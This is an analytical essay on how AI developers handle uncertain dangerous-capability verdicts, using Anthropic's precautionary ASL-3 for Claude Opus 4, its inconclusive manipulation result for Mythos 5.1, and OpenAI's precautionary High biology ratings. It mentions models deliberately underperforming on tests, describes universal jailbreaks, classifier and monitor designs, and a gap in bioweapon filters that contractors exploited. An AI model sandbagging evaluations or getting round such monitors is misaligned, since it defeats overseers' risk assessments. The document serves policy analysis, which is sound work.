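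"Cannot rule out" is a statement about evidence. It is true of a model that plainly has the capability, and also of a harmless model that nobody has tested properly. A better test can make it false without any change to the model. OpenAI used the phrase about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, a few weeks before it determined that the model had reached the Critical threshold. "Inconclusive" is narrower, because the developer is also saying that it cannot confirm the capability.

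A developer that doubts whether a model has reached a threshold can choose to treat it as if it had. This choice is a precautionary designation when the developer applies a higher threshold's safeguards without determining that the model reached that threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent in 2025. The developer can reverse the choice later. Anthropic noted that it might turn off its ASL-3 measures if it determined that a model under them had not crossed the threshold.

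A few thresholds include uncertainty in their definitions. One in Anthropic's current policy covers AI systems with so much access and autonomy that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that would make a catastrophe much more likely. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model could do this, it would be close to conceding that the model had reached the threshold.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

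Whether a "cannot rule out" or "inconclusive" result leads to stronger safeguards depends on the default in the developer's policy. For example, two developers, C and D, might test the same model and agree that there is a 40% chance it has reached a threshold. If both would consider the capability ruled out at 10% or below and shown at 90% or above, both must regard the evidence as inconclusive.

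C's policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has ruled the capability out, so C announces that it is treating the model as having reached the threshold, and adds the safeguards. D's policy requires them only once the company has shown that the model has the capability, so D announces "not reached" and releases the model with the safeguards it already had. Anyone who saw only the two announcements would assume that the companies had obtained different results.

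The default also affects how much new evidence each company needs before it changes course. A 40% chance corresponds to odds of 2 to 3. For C to drop the safeguards, the odds must fall to 1 to 9, so the new evidence has to favour "harmless" by a factor of 6:

(2/3) ÷ (1/9) = 6.

For D to add them, the odds must rise to 9 to 1, so the new evidence has to favour "dangerous" by a factor of 13.5:

9 ÷ (2/3) = 13.5.

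If C and D use the nearly saturated test described earlier, which dangerous models pass 99% of the time and harmless ones 90% of the time, a single failure divides the odds that the model is dangerous by ten. That brings the chance down to about 6%, which is low enough for C. Each pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1, so D would need 28 independent passes in a row. With such a test, D could keep reporting "not reached" for a very long time, however dangerous the model was.

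The two rules also give developers different reasons to test. Under D's rule, a company that tests little is likely to avoid having to add safeguards, because it will find little evidence of danger. Under C's rule, a company can avoid adding safeguards only if it has good evidence, so it has a reason to test well. That reason largely disappears once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant mitigations are already in place. The public is then better protected but learns less about what the model can do.

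Anthropic's 2025 policy followed C's rule. After moving a doubtful model up to ASL-3 by default, Anthropic also had to confirm, under the same burden of proof, that the model was far enough below the next set of thresholds. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold.

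For the High threshold, OpenAI's framework is closer to D's rule. A model with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold falls under the framework and its tests, but OpenAI requires the High safeguards for models that reach the threshold. The framework's list of options for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI does not present as complete, includes no verdict for a case that remains doubtful after further research. The rule for the Critical threshold is stricter, because models that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach it also need additional safeguards during development.

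OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious than its written rule requires, as with the designation of ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's written policy has also moved closer to OpenAI's. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it stopped basing its recommendations on AI Safety Levels. It now recommends that once a model crosses the threshold for known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, but neither its list of thresholds nor its rules for those reports include the old default for cases in which it cannot tell. The company still treats doubtful models conservatively for CB-1, but now more by its own judgment than because of an explicit rule.

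### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the real threshold so that doubtful cases don't arise close to it. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert leads to a response plan, which gives the company time to investigate and prepare.

The alert threshold has to be low enough to allow for progress between rounds of tests. As an invented example, suppose that a model reaches the critical level when it can solve 80% of a set of hard hacking tasks, that the alert threshold is 60%, and that Google DeepMind tests every three months. If its models improve by 5 points a month, a model that scores 59% today will have a successor that scores 74% in the next round, which triggers the alert before the critical level is reached. If they improve by 10 points a month, the successor scores 89%, and the first alert comes after the critical level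 has been passed. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level must therefore be at least the monthly rate of progress multiplied by the months between tests, which is 15 points in the first case and 30 in the second. A developer that expects faster progress has to lower the threshold or test more often.

A model can reach one threshold for a risk but not a higher one, so its results can seem to conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical capability level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of technology companies' published terms. A headline saying the model had "reached Google's cyber threshold" would be accurate only for the alert threshold, not for the level that calls for the strongest safeguards.

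The same entry records that mitigations remained active. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying mitigations before models reach critical levels as part of its standard approach, so an outsider cannot tell from the mitigations how confident the company was in its verdict on the critical level.

A mistaken alert leads only to an investigation and some early preparation, so the exact position of the alert line is less contentious than that of the critical level. But once a model has passed the alert line, someone must still decide whether it has reached the critical level, and small trials and imperfect elicitation make that difficult. If each new model also passes the line, the company gets no new warning from the alert, much as it learns little from a saturated test.

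An alert threshold is a result on a test, whereas Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels describe abilities that are dangerous in themselves, though less so than those at critical levels. Under *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching a tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk. The company can be just as unsure whether a model has reached a tracked level as whether it has reached a critical one, but it no longer has to choose between full safeguards and none.

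Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks separately against the critical and the tracked levels. It also covers independent testing and the possibility that the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed. Those checks matter most for a verdict of "not reached", because a model that deliberately underperformed would get the same low scores as one that lacked the ability.

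### The manipulation test of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic published an "inconclusive" verdict on whether Mythos 5.1 had reached a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold comes from Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models.

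The framework has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish, choosing its targets systematically, with less than 10% human oversight. For Tier 2, the model must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

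To test this, Anthropic had helpful-only versions of its models run campaigns lasting several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms. The models had tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results, and had to cope with account bans and posting limits. The goal was to depress turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level.

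| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. The company gave two reasons for not concluding that the model had reached Tier 2: the test appeared saturated, with the model at or near the maximum score, and Claude simulated the campaign's targets.

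The argument from saturation is only partly convincing. The other three models scored between 18.5 and 26.0, so the test still distinguishes Mythos 5.1 from them. A saturated test can't measure how much better a model might do on harder tasks, but a high score is evidence that the model can do the tasks in the test. Saturation would be a serious problem if Tier 2 began close to the maximum score, because models on either side of the threshold could then score about the same. Anthropic did not give the score at which Tier 2 begins, so readers cannot check whether it is close to the maximum.

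The simulated targets are a better reason for doubt. Tier 2 depends partly on whether a real person comes to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts, and both can only be tested with people. More simulated runs would not resolve this doubt.

This also means that the test alone could never have produced a verdict of "reached". It can support "not reached", because a model that cannot keep a campaign going fails Tier 2 whatever effect its messages would have on people. Anthropic used it this way in July 2026, when it found Opus 5 to be "well below the capability needed" for an autonomous operation. By the company's reasoning, a high score leaves the question open, so "inconclusive" is the most serious verdict a model can receive on Tier 2 until Anthropic has tests with human participants or other evidence about real people.

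The verdict committed Anthropic to very little. Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to improve its mitigations while developing a more realistic test. It set no deadline for the test, named no additional safeguard and did not say what result would be conclusive. It also reported that the fully trained versions of the models refused to take part in the campaigns. Those refusals make misuse less likely, but they are evidence about the safeguards, not the models' underlying capability.

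Anthropic's 2025 policy never covered manipulation, because Anthropic considered persuasion too poorly understood at the time to include in its commitments. If the policy had covered it, failing to show that the model was far enough below Tier 2 would have triggered the stronger safeguards by default. Anthropic's account of its voluntary commitments shows that it still handles manipulation through the compliance framework.

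OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because the risk did not meet its criteria for inclusion, and it now relies on usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI would therefore not need to reach a verdict on a similar score under the framework. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) includes harmful manipulation among the company's risk domains.

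An example framework that METR (2025) wrote for a hypothetical developer includes a firmer obligation. For each risk, including manipulation, the developer describes the mitigations required at each tier and determines whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds mitigations and reassesses it. The developer could call the evidence about a model's capability inconclusive, but would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable in the meantime. Anthropic's discussion of the manipulation result did not include that decision.

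## Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It did so in response to a doubt about biological weapons, although it had not determined that the model needed the safeguards. By contrast, it named no new safeguard after its inconclusive manipulation result for Mythos 5.1 sixteen months later.

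The doubt concerned the CBRN-3 threshold, which, like its successor CB-1, covered significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic compared this help with what the same people could have achieved using online resources from 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year. A model far enough below the threshold needed only ASL-2, the company's baseline, which included security against opportunistic thieves and training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

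### The warning from Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 in February 2025, and the evidence in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* was already mixed. In two trials, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside contractors averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%, so scores were about 2.1 times as high with the model in both trials.

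Anthropic had set several thresholds for interpreting these scores. Its threat analysis suggested that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5× or more would add significant risk. It had also registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, and that scores below 50% would suggest several key steps were wrong. Sonnet 3.7's uplift was well below 2.8×, but its users' average scores were at or above 50%. The model also scored 69.7% on a long virology task, where a score below 50% would have been evidence for ruling ASL-3 out and a score above 80% would have been evidence for ruling it in.

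Anthropic still judged the model far enough below CBRN-3. No participant had produced a convincing plan without critical failures, and Deloitte's experts found that the model made errors that would have prevented success in the real world. The team that ran the tests and a second team that criticises its findings argued through several rounds before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. Anthropic also warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

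Anthropic acted on that warning early. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that after the Sonnet 3.7 launch it decided to put the stronger protections on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet determined they were necessary. It wanted them working before they were required and expected to need practice. Anthropic therefore planned to use ASL-3 before it had finished testing Opus 4.

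### The evidence on Opus 4

Anthropic ran the planning trial again with outside contractors, in groups of 8 to 10 people. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53×. The company also ran a set of automated tests and had Deloitte's biosecurity specialists question the model for three days.

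| Test | Opus 4 | Anthropic's line | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.53× | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | Below the lower line, but up from 1.53× for Sonnet 3.7 |
| Expert questioning | Substantially more risk in parts of the process, but critical errors remained | None fixed | Mostly up |
| Long virology tasks, first | 0.83 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | Above the upper line |
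| Long virology tasks, second | 0.72 | Same | Between the lines |
| Virology quiz | Above the experts' average | 22.1%, the experts' average | Crossed, but Sonnet 3.7 had crossed it too |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 | Not reached |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | No design both worked and evaded screening | One complete success | Not reached |
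| Laboratory knowledge questions | Human level on 3 of 4 sets | All 4 sets | Not reached |

The strongest signs of danger were the virology tasks, the planning trial and the experts' reactions. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But most of the improvement on the virology tasks came from designing genetic sequences, and less from writing laboratory protocols. The score of 0.83 was also the best of five attempts.

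Two results were reassuring. Claude Opus 4 scored no better than earlier models on the weapons knowledge test, although Anthropic considered the test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Every participant in the planning trial made critical mistakes, with or without the model. Anthropic had given the same reason for clearing Sonnet 3.7, so by May it evidently no longer thought such mistakes were enough to show that a model was safe.

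The trial result was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable, because a single participant could have changed the result. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 63 ÷ 22.5, or exactly 2.8. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

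The result depended on the grading as much as on the participants. Deloitte had updated its rubric since the previous round, and under the new version Sonnet 3.7's uplift fell from about 2.1× to 1.53×, but the 2.8× threshold did not change. If the new rubric lowered Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, the old one would have given about 3.5×, well over the threshold. The effect on Opus 4 may not have been proportional, but a threshold cannot settle a close case if the model falls below it under one version of the rubric and above it under another.

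No model could have reached the upper line of 5×, because the control group averaged 25% and even a perfect score in the other group would have produced a ratio of only 4. As an alternative, Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably corresponds to the 80% average it had registered for Sonnet 3.7. Participants using Opus 4 averaged 17 points less than that.

Anthropic knew that writing a plan was an imperfect substitute for carrying it out. To be conservative, it applied its real-world thresholds to the written trial, and it used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from the test results. A few weeks later, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a newsletter article from the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned whether developers' tests captured a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. That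 July, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with having run such a trial.

### Why Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 but not ASL-3

Anthropic divides its dangerous capability tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. Rule-out tests cover abilities that a dangerous model would need, so a poor score suggests the model isn't dangerous. Rule-in tests require consistent success at tasks close to the real threat and usually involve human trials, which makes them harder and more expensive to run. For Opus 4, the company prioritized rule-out tests, so high scores mostly left it unsure whether the model was dangerous.

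Claude Opus 4 was much further from the next threshold, CBRN-4, which covered substantial help for moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to perform about as well as a world-class, state-backed team. Knowledge that helps a beginner may be of little use to a team with PhD-level skills.

Opus 4 also showed little improvement on the tests for this threshold. On questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, it averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference within the margins of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models tested scored clearly below Anthropic's cutoff for ruling out the capability. On one of the other two, half the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 exceeded the cutoff, but models could score highly on some of the tasks by looking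 up published answers. A specialist who questioned Opus 4 for two days found some uplift in at least one place but judged it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 overall.

This evidence was weaker than "ruled out" suggests. Anthropic acknowledged that the creative biology test had no clear passing score and gave only weak evidence, and that the test's developers expected human experts to score about 10%. Only one specialist did the questioning. Much of the argument was that Opus 4 was not much more capable than Sonnet 3.7, which depended on the earlier judgment that Sonnet 3.7 was far from the threshold. The conclusion was probably still right, because a model whose users kept making critical mistakes in their plans was unlikely to transform the work of a state laboratory.

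Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. The company could show this for Opus 4 with the CBRN-4 threshold, but not with CBRN-3. If the policy had instead required proof that a model had reached the threshold, the same evidence would have left Opus 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic did conclude that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need ASL-3. Sonnet 4's uplift in the planning trial was 1.70×, though participants used an earlier version that was probably weaker, and the experts found the model similar to Sonnet 3.7. Its virology scores of 0.55 and 0.635 fell between the two thresholds, where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation, so the decision depended on the other evidence. If the planning trial had been the only evidence, Anthropic's cutoff would have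 been somewhere between 1.70×, which it accepted, and Opus 4's 2.53×, which it did not.

Anthropic could not have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 without breaking its policy, because it had not shown that the model was far enough below CBRN-3. Its announcement described ASL-3 as something the policy allowed so that the company could "err on the side of caution", which made it sound more optional than it was. Anthropic did choose to release the model with the stronger safeguards instead of waiting for more tests, and preparing early had made that choice easier. In February, when the safeguards were still incomplete, a "cannot rule out" verdict on Sonnet 3.7 would have meant interim measures or a delay. Anthropic therefore had an incentive to avoid that verdict, though there is no evidence that this influenced its decision.

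### What Anthropic switched on

The main new protection against misuse was a set of blocking classifiers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable conversations. At first they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also included chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Slower classifiers scanned conversations afterwards for attacks the first set had missed.

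Anthropic designed these measures mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards on almost any question. It paid outsiders to report them, hired firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and prepared to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Anthropic could exempt customers with a legitimate need from some of the blocking after checking their organisation, its security and its record of following the rules.

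Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Because the files are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit, which gives the company a better chance of noticing.

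The policy required the safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It argued that the drawbacks of guarding against every path, or of requiring complete effectiveness, would outweigh the benefits. It applied the same standard to models that had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold and to models that it had not ruled out as having crossed it, so the uncertainty about Opus 4 did not weaken the standard for its safeguards. Anthropic could reverse the decision to use ASL-3 if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

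### The dispute over earlier promises

On the day of the release, the online publication Obsolete accused Anthropic, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, of abandoning a 2023 policy commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to the article, the definition was to include capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to those thresholds. By May 2025 the policy contained thresholds for the next level but no such tests, and Anthropic planned to describe the ASL-4 safeguards in a later update.

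An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was out of date. Since October 2024, "ASL" had referred to sets of safeguards rather than kinds of model. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying that the board of directors had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission.

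Obsolete was right that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, but its claim that Anthropic did so quietly is only partly fair. Anthropic disclosed the decision in the policy document's changelog for 31 March 2025, seven weeks before the release, but the main version history on its website did not clearly flag the change.

Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in matching levels, so tying each set of tests to the next level added needless complexity. That is a good reason to reorganise the thresholds, but it does not explain why the company could not define tests for the next biological threshold in advance. Doing so might have helped with Opus 4, because one of the tests Anthropic used to rule out ASL-4 had no agreed passing score, and readers could not tell what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

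On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the set of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Anthropic argued that the main danger under CBRN-3 was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. The first argument is plausible if a thief keeps the weights or sells them to one buyer, but weaker if the thief posts them online, since a single leak could then give everyone an unguarded copy.

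Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it, which looks bad. But Obsolete acknowledged that the company seemed to be keeping most of its commitments and was adding substantial protections without being sure they were needed. The article also described Opus 4 as a model that Anthropic had "classified as risky", which presented a precaution as a finding. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, had made that reading easier by telling *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested people might be able to use the model to synthesise something like the virus that causes COVID-19.

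### What became of the doubt

Anthropic never settled whether Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3, and its attention soon moved to the next level. The contents page of the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers the August 2025 update Claude Opus 4.1, lists the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and the ASL-3 tests as additional. Anthropic continued to describe its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, made because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training.

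The 153-person laboratory trial might have helped show whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, because its participants could use the model. But its main result was inconclusive. Even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of Opus 4, because participants could also use other developers' models. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had stronger models and little practical reason to return to the question.

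That month, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 with CB-1. It "conservatively" treats models less capable than Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, which keeps the safeguards in place without establishing whether those models have the capabilities. The finding on Mythos 5.1 does not settle the question for Opus 4, since a much stronger model could cross a threshold even if Opus 4 did not.

### The gap in the classifiers

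In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its precautionary safeguards had been missing from some platforms for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

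The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the systems meant to catch dangerous conversations afterwards never received them. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by CB-1. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026. Its 2025 policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users only if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Many of these contractors were neither adequately vetted nor monitored.

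Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

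This is fairly reassuring, but it depends heavily on the automated search. The 30 randomly chosen conversations came from the safeguard tests, so reading them could not show how often Sonnet 5 had missed dangerous material elsewhere.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Its threat model for Opus 4 assumes that an amateur would need repeated help over a long period. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes this assumption in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), arguing that someone stuck on one or two steps might get substantial help from a single exchange. In that case, the length of the conversations would be weaker evidence about the danger.

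Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk from its models as "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the rating should have been "low", and it thinks the discovery makes other such gaps more likely. A separate incident on the same platforms supports that view. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. That model was available to them without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes.

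## OpenAI's precautionary High rating in biology

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI took a similar precaution when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate websites and run code for users. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, the capability that defines its High threshold.

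Three months earlier, OpenAI had kept its reasoning model o3 below High. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, quotes OpenAI's finding that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help. On 7 August, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported no definitive evidence and used the same phrase as for o3, stating that the model "remains on the cusp".

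### The test results

OpenAI's own biology tests mostly cover laboratory work that has gone wrong. In the protocol test, for example, OpenAI gives the model a published procedure containing a serious error, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks how to fix the procedure. The tacit knowledge test covers what people usually learn only by doing the work or by knowing others in the field. SecureBio also ran its own tests, giving o3 and GPT-5 the full sets but trying ChatGPT agent by hand on selected questions.

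| Test | Experts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol errors (OpenAI) | 42% median, 54% consensus | Below both | Below both, but the best of the three | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge (OpenAI) | 63% for the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | Between the two, and the best of the three | Between the two | Between the two |
| Virology quiz (SecureBio) | 22.6% | 42.0% | Solved the questions o3 could solve and failed the 15 hard ones | 41.4% |
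| Human pathogens (SecureBio) | 30.8% | 58.3% | Below o3 on a sample | 53.7% |
| Molecular biology (SecureBio) | 32.4% | 49.2% | Below o3 on a sample | 48.0% |
| World-Class Biology (SecureBio) | No figure | 44.1% | 4 of 10 selected questions, against 1.5 for o3 | 47.6% |

GPT-5's and o3's scores are too similar to justify placing a threshold between the two models. o3 scored higher on three of SecureBio's four tests, and both models scored far above the experts on every test that had an expert score for comparison. In August, OpenAI introduced a harder troubleshooting test based on unpublished procedures that scientists had carried out themselves, and GPT-5 beat o3 on it by one percentage point.

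Some of the comparisons with experts were fragile. On OpenAI's protocol test, a version of o3 that could browse the web scored 43% in April, just above the median expert. By July, OpenAI had removed more cases in which the model might have found the answers online, and o3's score fell below the median. Tests of helpful-only versions can also understate what a model can do. On the human pathogen test, GPT-5's helpful-only version scored 42.9% and its ordinary version 53.7%, and o3 had a similar gap. Removing the models' refusals may have reduced their ability, or the helpful-only versions may have been weaker copies.

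Eight SecureBio staff found ChatGPT agent about as good as o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources, where it was better. It was also more accurate at identifying the most effective ways to cause harm, and it could retrieve information from obscure publications.

The World-Class Biology result is weaker evidence than it looks. SecureBio chose ten questions that depended on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. If the agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would have got four or more right about one time in twenty. On the pathogen and molecular biology samples, the agent apparently malfunctioned. It began answering after a single short step of reasoning, so its low scores there are poor evidence of its ability.

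OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields with laboratory experience, who are more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's High threshold. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

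### What changed between April and August

OpenAI attributed its July decision to cumulative progress. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several improvements that look minor individually could together push a model past it. This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the last one. A company whose models gain 3 points per release could be 15 points higher after five releases without ever reporting a notable increase.

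But a company can't use this argument to decide at which release to act. It could have justified treating o3 as High, and it fits GPT-5 poorly, because SecureBio found no overall improvement over o3. OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-5, mainly that it wanted to ensure "organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

OpenAI's safeguards had changed more than its models' scores. On 18 June, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that upcoming models would reach High, and it described the safeguards it was building for them. It was training models to withhold detailed laboratory help from the general public, running monitors that could block answers, preparing to ban or report users, hiring people to test the whole system by attacking it, and tightening security around the model weights. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes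 Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the threshold.

OpenAI had already applied early versions of these measures to o3 and used the experience to improve its monitors and human reviews. By July, two monitors checked all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether an answer was safe to show. On a deliberately difficult test set, the reasoning model caught 84% of the content it was meant to catch. About a third of what it flagged was acceptable, but OpenAI tolerated these false alarms so that the monitor would miss less.

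Outside testing had also grown. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them before launch. This testing revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards but did not establish whether the model had reached High capability in biology.

The same is true of a study in which OpenAI asked people to answer quizzes about making two known biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Most of the evidence came from contractors trained in science or engineering but not biology. They used the product with its safeguards on, so the study measured how much help got past the safeguards.

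| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) |
| Second agent | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) |

OpenAI tested whether the gain exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, which it considered a large effect, and obtained p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. The opposite test, which assumes a large effect, would give p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the data count against a large effect. They do not rule out a moderate one, since the 95% confidence interval for the first quiz runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

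The readiness of OpenAI's safeguards, one of four possible explanations for the new rating, accounts for most of the change. Better tools help explain the decision on ChatGPT agent, and outside testers documented what those tools added, but neither the tools nor the testing explains why GPT-5 was rated higher than o3. If OpenAI had rated o3 High in April, its framework would have required it to finish adequate safeguards before release. The safeguards were already running by August, so treating GPT-5 as High was much less of a burden on the company.

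A developer can reasonably require less evidence for a precaution once it becomes easy to take. But a rating chosen this way depends on the developer's preparations as well as the model's ability, so an outsider who sees o3 rated below High and GPT-5 rated High would wrongly infer that GPT-5 was more dangerous. OpenAI treated the two models more similarly than their ratings suggest, because it applied safeguards to o3 early.

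### Praise for acting before proof

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the July decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran argued that other developers should copy OpenAI's willingness to apply the High rating without definitive evidence. Teran also praised the detailed system card and the use of outside testers.

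The case for acting early is strong in biology because evidence of real misuse would come too late. OpenAI made the same point in June, writing that it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding on safeguards. It also acknowledged that its capability assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. More of the usual testing would not have removed that doubt before the launch.

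Teran's approval depended on how well the protections worked. A precautionary rating reduces risk only if the protections that come with it are effective. The open questions included how easily people could jailbreak the system, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would detect attempted misuse.

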